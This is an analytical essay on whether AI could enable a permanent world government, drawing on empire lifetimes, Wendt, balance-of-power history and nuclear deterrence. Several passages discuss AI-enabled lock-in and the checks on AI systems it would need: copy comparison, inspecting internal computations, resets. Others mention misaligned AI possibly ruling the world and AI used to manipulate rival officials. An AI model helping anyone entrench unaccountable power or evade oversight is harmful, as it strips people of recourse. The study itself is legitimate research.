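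Taagepera also measured how long large polities stayed above half their peak size. The median was 130 years, and it did not change over 5,000 years, even though empires became much bigger. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a similar cycle in which one polity grows powerful and then declines, and a new one only occasionally outgrows all its predecessors. This history gives some reason to expect that a world state will form one day, but little reason to expect it to last.

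### Wendt's case for a world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that a world state would form and would be stable. Wendt defines a world state as an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guesses that one will emerge within 100 to 200 years.

Wendt's argument starts from the fact that fear of one another drives states to compete for better weapons, which makes war more and more destructive. People also want recognition, which means having others accept that they have rights and may not be harmed without good reason. A state may recognise its own citizens but still kill foreigners in war simply because they belong to another group.

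Wendt describes five stages. In the first, states do not recognise one another's sovereignty and may conquer one another. They then recognise it but continue to fight limited wars. As those wars become more damaging, states agree to settle disputes peacefully. An aggressor could still ignore the agreement, so states promise to defend one another. But each state can withdraw that promise, so individuals and small countries press for an authority that can enforce it. Great powers have the least to gain from such an authority, but Wendt expects them to accept it as dangerous weapons spread to people who resent their privileges.

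Weapons alone would not be enough to create a world state, because fear of nuclear retaliation can make a world of separate states tolerable, as it did in the Cold War. Much of the pressure to form one must therefore come from the desire for recognition, which Wendt also relies on to hold the world state together. People would keep trying to break away from a world empire that refused to recognise them, but would have less reason to leave a state that recognised everyone as equal.

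According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, Wendt is something of an outlier, and practically nobody in the debates it covers supports a centralised, coercive world government. Vaughn Shannon objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it. Shannon also argued that calling a world state inevitable distracts from asking what would make one possible.

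AI raises another difficulty for Wendt, because it could let an unjust world state last as long as a just one. Unrecognised people can break up an empire only if they have some power over it. Wendt argues that suppressing them takes a lot of resources, but it might take few for a ruler whose soldiers and police were loyal machines. Wendt also borrows from Hegel the idea that a master can't be satisfied with the forced respect of a slave, but an unsatisfied ruler may still hold on to power.

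### How often single rule begins and ends

A simple model separates the chance that single rule begins from the chance that it ends. Suppose that in any year, a divided world has a chance a of coming under single rule, and a united world has a chance b of dividing again. Over a very long period, single rule must begin about as often as it ends. If s is the share of time the world spends under single rule, then (1 − s)a = sb, which gives

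s = a/(a + b)

Suppose a is one in 1,000. If a world state were as fragile as Taagepera's large polities, with a median life of 130 years, b would be about 0.53 per cent and the world would be united about 16 per cent of the time. The table keeps a fixed and varies b.

| Yearly chance that single rule ends | Median length of single rule | Long-run share of time under single rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53% | 130 years | 16% |
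| 0.1% | 690 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 91% |
| 0.0001% | 690,000 years | 99.9% |
| 0 | For ever | 100% |

If b is zero, the long-run share is 100 per cent for any a above zero, and a smaller a only delays the start of single rule. If a is one in 100,000, single rule has about a 10 per cent chance of beginning within 10,000 years, but will almost certainly begin within a million.

This gives a precise meaning to the claim that single rule is a stable attractor, a condition that the world tends to enter and then does not leave. Wendt considers the alternative, an endless cycle between world states and division, which the model produces whenever b is above zero. The writer Holden Karnofsky makes the same argument without algebra in *Weak point in “most important century”*. Societies that don't try to make their institutions permanent keep getting new chances to start trying, but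 a few years under a government that does try could be enough to succeed.

The argument weakens if division can also become permanent, for example because settled star systems are easy to defend. If this happens at a yearly rate c and b is zero, the chance that the world ends up under single rule is a/(a + c). With a at one in 1,000 and c at three in 1,000, that chance is 25 per cent.

### How AI could stop single rule from ending

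In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could bring b close to zero. They imagine most of the world's economic and military powers setting up an institution and giving it the means to defend itself. The institution could then pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They mainly argue that this would be feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

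Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. But the institution could store whole minds, such as digital copies of its founders or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with them. When a new question arose, it could run a copy and ask it.

Digital storage could keep these minds exactly as they were. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong at a particular point. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the version that most of them share, the chance of an error there falls to about 0.03 per cent. With 11 copies, it is about one in two billion. The institution could repair damaged copies before more errors accumulated, and keep copies around the world so that no local disaster destroyed them all.

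AI systems would also have to carry out the goals faithfully, which human subordinates often fail to do. Carneiro says that Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, replaced local chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons because they were more likely to stay loyal. An institution with AGI could have loyal AI systems do every essential job.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI will be loyal in this way. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that the problem would be easier for an institution with no rivals, because it could use AI no more capable than people and spend as much time and money as it liked on testing. They think AI systems with other goals will probably end up ruling the world if developers never solve the problem.

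Even loyal systems might change as they learned, so the institution would have to check them and their successors against the stored original. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the constitution they helped to write. Before a major decision, the institution could start up many copies of the original mind, present the evidence to each in a different order, and see whether they agreed. An AI that had spent years researching a problem might need approval for each new design from copies that had spent much less time on it. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises, inspect their internal computations and frequently reset them to an earlier state.

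### Removing the usual causes of regime change

When rulers have died, their successors have often had different aims. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Ending ageing would therefore do little to prolong most dictators' rule unless they also removed the other threats to it.

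Loyal AI forces would remove the risk that soldiers or police side with a rebellion, and AI could also watch for plots. In 2022, renting enough computer chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year. Watching all 8 billion people full time at that price would have cost several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. A decade at those rates would cut the yearly cost to roughly $300 to $15,000 per person.

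Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Its main remaining weakness might be cybersecurity, because one successful hack could do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

Other countries ended Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" after 12 years, and the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 prompted Japan to rearm with guns, which it had almost entirely given up. A world government would face no such foreign pressure, either from invasion or from competition with a more successful neighbour, unless it met an alien civilisation.

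New technology can also change which values spread, as when the printing press helped Protestantism. Such changes would stop once nothing important was left to invent. Even before then, a dominant institution would have so many more resources than anyone else that a new technology would be unlikely to put a weaker group in power.

Natural disasters would remain a threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that they have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of permanently ending human civilisation, or roughly one in a million per year (the fourth row of the table). An AI institution would be harder to destroy than humanity, because it could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the Sun.

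Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing values and preventing outside disruption. They are less sure that AI systems can be made and kept loyal. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### How a short hold on power could become permanent

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years. It uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

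Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, however long the period. After 20 periods, more than ten million years will have passed, and the government will still have a 12 per cent chance of being in power. It will almost certainly fall eventually. But if it learns from experience, so that its chance of losing power halves each period, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

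Leaders could start to entrench their rule without any plan for the distant future. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to speed up the social and technological changes that lead to wars and shifts in power. Leaders who only wanted to live out their natural lives in safety might therefore have to make their institutions far more stable than today's. After that, extending their rule further could take little extra effort.

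The same process could preserve better institutions. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have done something like this by writing liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States built the first superintelligence and used it to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders' choices could affect the very long-run future.

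### Why single rule might still end

An institution that uses many copies of an AI judge can correct random errors by comparing the copies' decisions, but it can't correct an error that every copy shares this way. If a bad argument persuades every copy that hears it, a majority vote offers no protection. Less-informed copies could object, but they might also reject a good argument because they didn't understand it.

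Learning could cause this kind of change even if the hardware worked perfectly. People's values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed up with what they know, and the same may be true of AI. An AI that has to protect "persons", for instance, might interpret the word differently after meeting new kinds of minds. Finnveden and colleagues admit they cannot rule out every source of such drift.

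As a last resort, the institution could ban troublesome arguments or stop philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate in this way. But if it stopped progress before it could leave Earth, it would end when the planet became uninhabitable, probably within one to two billion years.

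Factions could also form among systems that started out the same. In MacAskill's imagined regime staffed by copies of Stalin, each copy might want to be the one in charge, because people partly want things for themselves. AI designed without personal ambitions could avoid that, but branches of the institution might still interpret the institution's goals differently and come into conflict. A central interpreter would keep the branches together, but one error or takeover could then affect all of them.

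Mistakes in the founding text would last as long as the rest of it. Suppose the founders guarantee one vote per person for ever, and people later learn to create digital citizens cheaply. As Forethought points out, whichever country increased its population fastest could then take control. The rule would remain as written but would serve a group the founders never meant to favour. The founders could let later generations amend the text, but that would also give people who want to overturn the whole settlement a way to do it.

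Distance would make these problems harder to fix. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a settlement at one edge would wait some 200,000 years for an answer from the other. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that each expedition could carry its own copy of the original values and an agreed procedure for settling differences. This would preserve the text, but distant settlements might still decide differently on cases it did not cover. Even if each of a billion settlements had only a one-in-a-billion chance per year of abandoning the original values, an average of one would do so each year. Single rule would then depend on whether the others could contain it. A civilisation that only wanted to survive could avoid much of this by staying within a few neighbouring star systems.

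Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Better technology can prevent ageing and famine, but rival governments could still attack one another. Karnofsky discusses an objection from the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that populations would grow until nearly everyone had to work almost all the time to survive. The most productive and aggressive beings might then take over most of the galaxy, regardless of any society's constitution.

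This is a strong objection to the idea that any government could choose the future it wanted. It is weaker as an argument that a singleton would fall, because a singleton has no outside rivals. Competition could still return if the singleton let its own regions grow and fight. Karnofsky also thinks a large technological lead, or an agreement to divide the galaxy, might end military competition. But he is far from confident about lock-in and calls it one of the less developed parts of the argument that this could be the most important century.

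These objections make it doubtful that b would reach exactly zero. But AI could plausibly reduce it greatly, and value trade could suffer long before single rule became permanent. For example, a world government that lasted only 1,000 years could still decide who got the distant galaxies.

### Single rule with many owners

A world under single rule can still contain many value systems. Suppose an AI enforces a constitution that gives each of 8 billion people an equal share of all resources, protects their property and makes them keep their contracts. This world is a singleton because nobody can challenge the constitution. Even if the correct values are rare, some of these owners will probably come to hold them and can trade with everyone else, whereas an equally secure dictator probably won't hold them.

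Forethought makes a similar comparison between ways of governing the first AGI project. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth multiplies it by only about ten more. A coalition of democracies could therefore provide most of the gain in moral diversity even if much of the world had no vote, as long as the coalition's citizens kept real influence. To trade, they would also need resources they could use as they wished.

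A singleton could leave people a lot of freedom. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and is almost undetectable in daily life. Wendt's world state could keep national armies, local politics and different cultures, and could have no single leader. He thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it were extended to the whole world.

The technology that could make a dictatorship permanent could also protect a political order that allows change or compromise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could block all changes except those made in ways its members had approved, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. Groups that disagreed could also design an AI to enforce a compromise between them, and give it enough military power that no group could break the agreement by force.

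But the owners' bargaining power would depend on that constitution. An owner could refuse to sell a galaxy to a neighbour but could not defend it against the AI that enforced property rights. If a small group gained control over how the AI interpreted the constitution, power could pass from billions of owners to a handful of people without a war or any visible change of government. Even if the chance of this were only one in 10,000 each year, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be about 63 per cent.

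People in a divided world have some protection when their government turns bad. They may be able to emigrate, and other states may intervene or offer a better example to follow. Bostrom notes that a singleton would remove these protections, though a good one might deliberately keep many different societies within it.

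## What the history of state systems shows about balance and unification

A country that tries to rule the world gives every other country a reason to stop it. If the others reliably combined against it, single rule might almost never begin, even if it could last a long time once it did. Balance-of-power theory holds that they will. Its best-known modern advocate, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, argued that states with no government above them want to survive, so they resist any state that threatens to dominate the rest. They can form alliances against it, which Waltz called external balancing. They can also build their own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions, which he called internal balancing.

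Waltz thought that states had balanced against dominant powers in every century we know about, and balance-of-power theory still has defenders. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, writes that nobody should be surprised at how the world is reacting to Donald Trump's threats. But scholars developed the theory mainly from the history of modern Europe, where one attempt at domination after another failed, and Europe may be unusual.

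### How often balance has held

Nine scholars tested the theory on other parts of the world and published the results in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book's eight case studies cover the Assyrian Empire and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

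The results depend on how the scholars classified each case. A group of states counts as a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account. A balanced system has two or more leading powers. A system counts as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if some neighbours remain free. Rome's system therefore counts as hierarchical, although Rome never controlled the Parthian Empire to its east. An alliance counts as balancing only if its purpose is to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. Joining the strongest power to defeat a local enemy therefore does not count as balancing, even if the state that joins feels safer as a result.

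Kaufman and colleagues report that their cases ended in hegemony, or domination by one state, "over and over again". They also counted how many decades a much larger set of systems spent with one, two or several leading powers. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) reports that balanced and unbalanced periods were about equally common in this larger set, which covers more than 40 state systems and 7,500 years. It adds that most systems moved towards domination by one power over time, and that Europe was exceptional in avoiding it.

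This does not mean half of all state systems ended up under one government. Imperial China dominated East Asia for centuries, but its rulers mostly did not try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan. They exchanged gifts for tribute and expected elaborate ceremonies of respect. Korea's king kept his own army, treasury and subjects. This kind of hegemony leaves many power-holders in place, so it threatens value trade much less than conquest does.

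The count also includes fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Some of the systems overlapped, since Persia fought the Greeks and Rome later absorbed them. A long-lived empire adds dozens of decades to the total, though all of them may result from a single war. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, classified the distribution of power in East Asia every 25 years. The more than 100 observations fell into several long epochs, each stable in its own way, and Wilkinson found no evidence that any one arrangement is normal.

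Even so, the evidence is enough to reject a universal law. A single lasting empire would be an exception to Waltz's claim, and there have been many. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which discusses a review of four books on the subject, concludes that only a weak version of the theory may survive, in which states often try to balance but without any guarantee of success.

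### How Qin conquered its rivals

Ancient China shows that balancing can work for centuries and then fail. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, dates the start of China's state system to 656 BC, when Qi led an alliance that stopped Chu from expanding northwards. Over the next 370 years, Chu, Jin, Wu, Wei and Qi each became strong enough to alarm the others, but none conquered all the others. Some faced hostile alliances, Wu overextended itself and fell to a neighbour, and Jin split into three states.

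For most of this time Qin was a weak state on the western edge. In 356 BC it began reforms, many copied from its rivals. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability and built an administration that reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed most of what he produced beyond his basic needs, and conscripted him. Soldiers who won could earn land and servants, and those who deserted faced torture or death.

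Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the system's 161 wars involving great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51. Its victims responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat Qin but did not weaken it enough to stop its rise.

The six other major states had strong reasons to cooperate against Qin, but a state that fought Qin took the losses itself while its neighbours shared the benefit. The neighbours could also seize its land while its army was away. The six fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often attacked while they were doing so.

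Qin's rivals also misjudged which state was most dangerous. Until 288 BC, Qi was at least as strong as Qin. Qin helped turn the other states against Qi, and in 284 BC an alliance crushed it. Qin was now clearly the main threat, but its rivals had just defeated the state best able to resist it. Kaufman and colleagues describe a general danger that states combining against an established power may clear the way for a new one.

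Qin was also unusually willing to deceive. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. The king broke the alliance, but Qin gave him only six *li*. He attacked in revenge, lost badly and had to give up land. In 279 BC Qin persuaded Zhao, the strongest remaining state, to stay at peace while it seized the western half of Chu. Seventeen years later Qin attacked Zhao. After two years of fighting without victory, it bribed Zhao's officials to have their best general dismissed, and then won.

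By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory in the system. Hui thinks the other six states could no longer have matched it even by combining their forces, but warns against concluding from such calculations that Qin was bound to win. Ten years later, an alliance under a single commander drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the commander, a Wei general, wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that.

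Copying Qin's reforms might have saved its rivals, and most had tried similar ones earlier. But reform takes money, soldiers and time. Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that the losers could not recover, while Han and Wei gave up land without fighting in the hope of being left alone. Qin began its final campaigns in 236 BC and conquered its last rival, Qi, 15 years later.

The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, after the emperor had kept expanding and driven his overtaxed subjects to revolt. The Han dynasty rebuilt the empire using much of Qin's administration. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines two later periods, in the third and sixth centuries AD, when three states divided China among themselves. Oxford University Press therefore overstates the case in saying that the region never again broke up into rival states. Perhaps more importantly, China tended to reunify after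 breaking up, as it did after both of these periods.

### Why Europe stayed divided

After Rome fell, Europe did not return to lasting rule by a single dominant empire. According to a Cato Institute review of Walter Scheidel's work, Roman citizens and allied peoples together made up about three quarters of Europe's inhabitants. In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel argues that Europe then broke with a pattern common elsewhere, in which one large empire followed another. France on the eve of Napoleon's conquests had about 25 million people, perhaps one European in seven. Napoleon raised the share of Europeans under French rule a good deal, but only for a few years, whereas Qin ended up ruling everyone in the Warring States.

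Hui attributes part of the difference to how European rulers paid for war. From the late fifteenth century, the kings of France and their Habsburg rivals hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but left both sides close to bankruptcy and too weak to hold what they conquered, so each could weaken the other but not defeat it completely.

The French Revolution removed many of these weaknesses. France introduced mass conscription, national taxes and promotion by merit, much as Qin had done. Napoleon came close to dominating the continent, but he failed where Qin had succeeded.

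| | Qin | France under Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 20 million in all seven states together | About 25 million in France |
| Army of 600,000 | Entirely Qin's own people, against Chu in 226–223 BC | About half supplied by allies, against Russia in 1812 |
| Defeated armies | Killed in large numbers | Often needed as allies, and later able to rearm |
| Conquered land | Became new Qin prefectures | Hard to absorb because local administration was weak |
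| Use of money | Qin bribed its rivals' officials | Britain used its wealth to win over France's allies |

France's sudden transformation also alarmed its neighbours, while Qin rose more gradually and for decades looked like one of several rising states. Some scholars doubt that balancing had much to do with the result. John Vasquez, for example, argues that Napoleon defeated himself by expanding too far. Hui replies that any state trying to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutral states and allies too, so what matters is how and when it does so. This account is plausible, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive.

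Researchers can test a geographic explanation more systematically. Scheidel points to coastlines, mountain ranges, large flood plains and distance from the Eurasian steppe, the grassland from which mounted armies attacked settled societies. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) turned part of this idea into a computer model in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*. They divided the map into small hexagonal cells, each with its real terrain and farmland. Neighbouring states fight over cells, with the result depending on their resources and the ground between them, and regions can also break away. The researchers ran the simulation many times, for hundreds of rounds each.

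In the model, China tended to unify and Europe to stay divided. Differences in terrain were enough to produce this result, because mountains separate several of Europe's best regions for building a state. But terrain was not necessary, since the model gave the same result when it used differences in farmland instead. Northern China has one large and very productive core, and a state that controls such a core can outmatch its neighbours even if the land between them is difficult to cross. This fits Hui's observation that the Warring States had serious barriers too, including the Yellow River, the Yangtze and several mountain ranges.

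The threat from the steppe may have helped hold China together. Suppose defending a northern frontier costs 100 units a year, and ten equal states share the land behind it. The northernmost state has to pay for the defence alone or persuade the other nine to contribute, though they are safe as long as somebody pays. A single empire can tax all ten regions. Europe faced attacks from several directions, including Vikings from the north and Magyars from the east, so one distant capital was less useful. This reasoning explains China's repeated reunification better than it explains Qin's conquest, since the first great steppe empire, that of the Xiongnu, formed only after Qin had defeated its rivals.

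Political history probably mattered as well. From the eleventh century, popes fought emperors and kings for control of the Church, which made it harder for any ruler to command all of western Europe. A continent with different geography might have had such conflicts and still been reunited by force, but there is no way to test this.

### Land powers and sea powers

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) studies European alliances over five centuries. It finds that great powers often combined against a state that threatened to dominate Europe by land, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval strength became more concentrated, opposing alliances became rarer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it.

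Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. A French army on the Rhine threatened the survival of France's neighbours. A British fleet might threaten their trade and colonies, but many of them could gain by trading with Britain. For the same reason, Levy and Thompson are not puzzled that no large alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War.

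A country that outgrew the world as Davidson describes could resemble a sea power more than Qin. The leader might sell cheap medicine, robots and advice, so each customer would have something to lose by joining an alliance against it. By the time the leader could take whatever it wanted, the others might be too weak to resist. So the lack of an invasion threat makes balancing less likely, but it is poor evidence that a lead is harmless.

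Balancing is more common when only three powers remain. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* looks at the two Chinese cases and at the kingdoms that fought over the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. But when one of the three suddenly declined, the others had a strong incentive to seize its possessions before their rival did. If AI made one great power much weaker than the others within a few years, they might target it before considering whether to protect it.

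### How long empires lasted

Unification has usually been temporary, as Taagepera's median of 130 years for large polities suggests. Arbesman (2011) used some of Taagepera's data to study the full lifetimes of 41 ancient empires. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if an old empire were as likely to fall in a given year as a young one.

In MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, a government uses each period in power to make its rule more secure in the next. Past empires had the same incentive, and some ruled for centuries, but as a group they do not seem to have become more secure with age. They lacked the tools that Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to provide, such as exact copies of the founders' minds. The history therefore suggests that permanent rule would require something new, but it does not show whether AI would be enough.

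Taagepera also found that political units suddenly became much larger around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that such jumps might happen because empires can expand quickly when rulers develop better ways to govern and communicate. AI could plausibly cause another jump.

The dates may be unreliable. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) criticises a later study for relying on a claim that the Median empire, in what is now Iran, reached the Indus river in 600 BC. The post's author had not seen that claim anywhere else in five years of reading about ancient Persia. Taagepera compiled his lists in the 1970s, when sources in English paid too much attention to Europe, and historians have since changed their minds about some of the empires. The jump would probably still appear after a correction, because the Persian Empire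 was certainly enormous a century later. But a single doubtful border can change which empire counts as the largest and when.

### What AI would change

None of these historical studies covers AI, so we can only infer its effects. Its effect on geographic barriers is perhaps the easiest to judge. Mountains and seas slowed conquest because soldiers, animals and food had to cross them, but even then, how much they slowed it depended on technology. As Kaufman and colleagues note, the narrow sea between Asia and Greece hindered the Persians, while the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route for their empire. Aircraft and missiles have already weakened these barriers. Autonomous weapons that need no food, and cyberattacks that are unaffected by terrain, would weaken them further on Earth.

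The other half of the fractured-land model, the distribution of productive land, may matter more. Chips, electricity and robot factories could become what farmland was to ancient states. The chip industry now has several cores, since ASML's machines come from the Netherlands and the most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan. If one country used AI to rebuild every step of chipmaking at home, it would have something like the advantage northern China got from its large concentration of productive farmland, and natural barriers would not protect other countries.

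Outside powers also helped keep Europe divided. When a state at the centre grew too strong, countries on the edge joined the struggle, as Russia and later the United States did. Expanding empires sometimes created new opponents by pushing neighbouring tribes to form their own states. Today's state system covers the planet, so no outside power is left to restore the balance. AI could bring back outside powers only by making independent settlements in space possible.

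Two thousand years ago, up to half of humanity lived under either Rome or Han China, as Scheidel notes in *Rome and China* (2009), but neither empire could conquer the other, and both had enemies beyond their borders. Some of the empires in Taagepera's lists fell to such enemies. A world state would have no outside enemies, so those lists may understate how long it could last. They may also understate how hard it would be to create, because no conqueror has ever had to govern the whole planet.

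The burden of governing conquered people has often limited empires more than hostile alliances have. Suppose seven states compete. The strongest has a strength of 1.5 and the others have 1 each, so it can beat any one of them but not all six together. The table compares a conqueror that gains all the strength of each state it defeats with one that loses 0.2 each time because garrisons and revolts use up more strength than the land adds.

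| States conquered | Combined strength of the remaining rivals | Conqueror's strength if conquest pays | Conqueror's strength if conquest costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

If a conqueror gains more strength from each conquest than it loses, its rivals have to unite before the third state falls, because after that they are too weak to stop it even together. If it loses more than it gains, they can safely do nothing, because after three victories it is weaker than any one of the remaining rivals.

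AI would probably make conquest more rewarding. Ancient conquerors gained land and the people who worked it, and those people could strike, hide their harvest or rebel. Nationalism later made foreign rule even harder to sustain and helped to end the European colonial empires. A conqueror with robot workers and loyal AI police would need little from the population. The main exception is that a defeated country could destroy what the conqueror wanted. Farmland survives a war, but defenders might wipe their AI systems and wreck their data centres within hours. The conqueror would then gain only land, minerals and sunlight, which might still be enough if it could quickly build robots to use them.

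Kaufman and colleagues point out that scholars disagree about whether conquest has been profitable even in modern times. If AI makes domestic growth fast enough, the question may matter much less. A country whose economy doubles every year gains as much from one year of peace as from conquering a rival its own size, with less risk.

AI could either reduce or worsen free-riding among the weaker states. Qin's rivals could not trust one another to keep fighting. AI systems that monitored each member's contribution, or contracts that automatically penalised a state for leaving, might have held an alliance together. Such an agreement would be far easier to reach than one among millions of galaxy owners, because only a few governments would need to sign. AI commanders might also be harder to bribe than Zhao's officials, though an enemy who hacked one would gain far more than by bribing an official.

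The same technology would help an aspiring ruler divide its opponents. Qin needed spies and corrupt courtiers to spread a rumour about one general. A government with superhuman AI could learn what each official in every rival capital feared or wanted, and make each a different offer. Secrecy could also make the threat harder to recognise. Qin's neighbours could see its armies and count the cities it had taken, but a government or company might make its most important advances inside a guarded data centre.

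Speed may be the greater problem. From 284 BC everyone could see that Qin was the main threat, and Qin took another 27 years to gain half of the territory. If events moved 100 times as fast, the same interval would last just over three months. AI negotiators could draft a treaty in minutes, but presidents and parliaments would still have to decide whether to risk a war over it. Governments that waited for proof of the leading power's intentions might get it too late. They would have a better chance of responding in time if they agreed beforehand on what would trigger a joint response.

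A successful alliance would preserve independent states, but not necessarily the power of the people in them. Hui (2005) finds that citizenship rights emerged in both ancient China and early modern Europe during centuries of competition between states. States that competed with automated armies would have less reason to grant such rights.

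## How deterrence, defence and space settlement could keep power divided

Qin's rivals needed one another because none of them could hold out alone. If each state could protect itself, or ensure that an attacker would lose more than it gained, power might stay divided without any alliance.

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the defence has the advantage when it is easier to protect and hold territory than to take it. One test is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If 50 cents is enough, the state can safely face a rival that spends up to twice as much. Defence-dominance means that holding territory or resources is much cheaper than taking them.

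Mutual vulnerability can also prevent conquest. No country can keep its cities safe from a large nuclear attack, but Jervis pointed out that attacking still makes no sense if the attacker will be destroyed in return, so the result resembles a world in which the defence has the advantage. Better protection makes a defence-dominant world safer, but under mutual vulnerability a shield that works for only one side leaves the other defenceless.

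### Nuclear weapons after AI

Nuclear weapons protect a weaker state if enough of them would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this ability to strike back matters more than who wins the race to AGI. A country might have millions of expertly piloted drones and still not dare to invade a state that could destroy its cities.

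To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of a weaker state's warheads at once. Suppose the weaker state has 200 warheads, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one before launch. The chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the attacker would need to be about 99.95 per cent likely to destroy each warhead. The task would be much easier if the warheads shared a weakness. For example, if every warhead needs a launch order sent over the same network, one successful attack on that network could stop them all.

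AI might help an attacker find an enemy's weapons and block its launch orders. Goldstein and Salib discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that superintelligent AI could locate the weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual deterrence. A nuclear strike on the enemy's nuclear forces could then start and end a great-power war within hours.

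Goldstein and Salib are unsure that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, partly because the weapons are simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and today's weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Many American warheads are on submarines hundreds of feet down, and seawater limits how much information about engine noise can reach even a very intelligent listener. The command systems that send launch orders may be easier to attack.

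AI could also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine and software that inserts false images into a satellite feed. It predicts that any decisive advantage would be brief and hard to measure at the time. This is plausible between rivals with similar AI, but less so if one side has the million-fold advantage in effective compute that Davidson considered. Even a brief advantage could be enough for a leader willing to strike at once.

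States that feared losing their deterrent might take desperate measures. Goldstein and Salib suggest that such states could let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that passes launch authority down the ranks if an attack cuts off its leaders.

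Such systems could preserve a balance for decades but are poorly suited to doing so for ever. If five states each had a system with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one accidental launch within 200 years would be 63 per cent.

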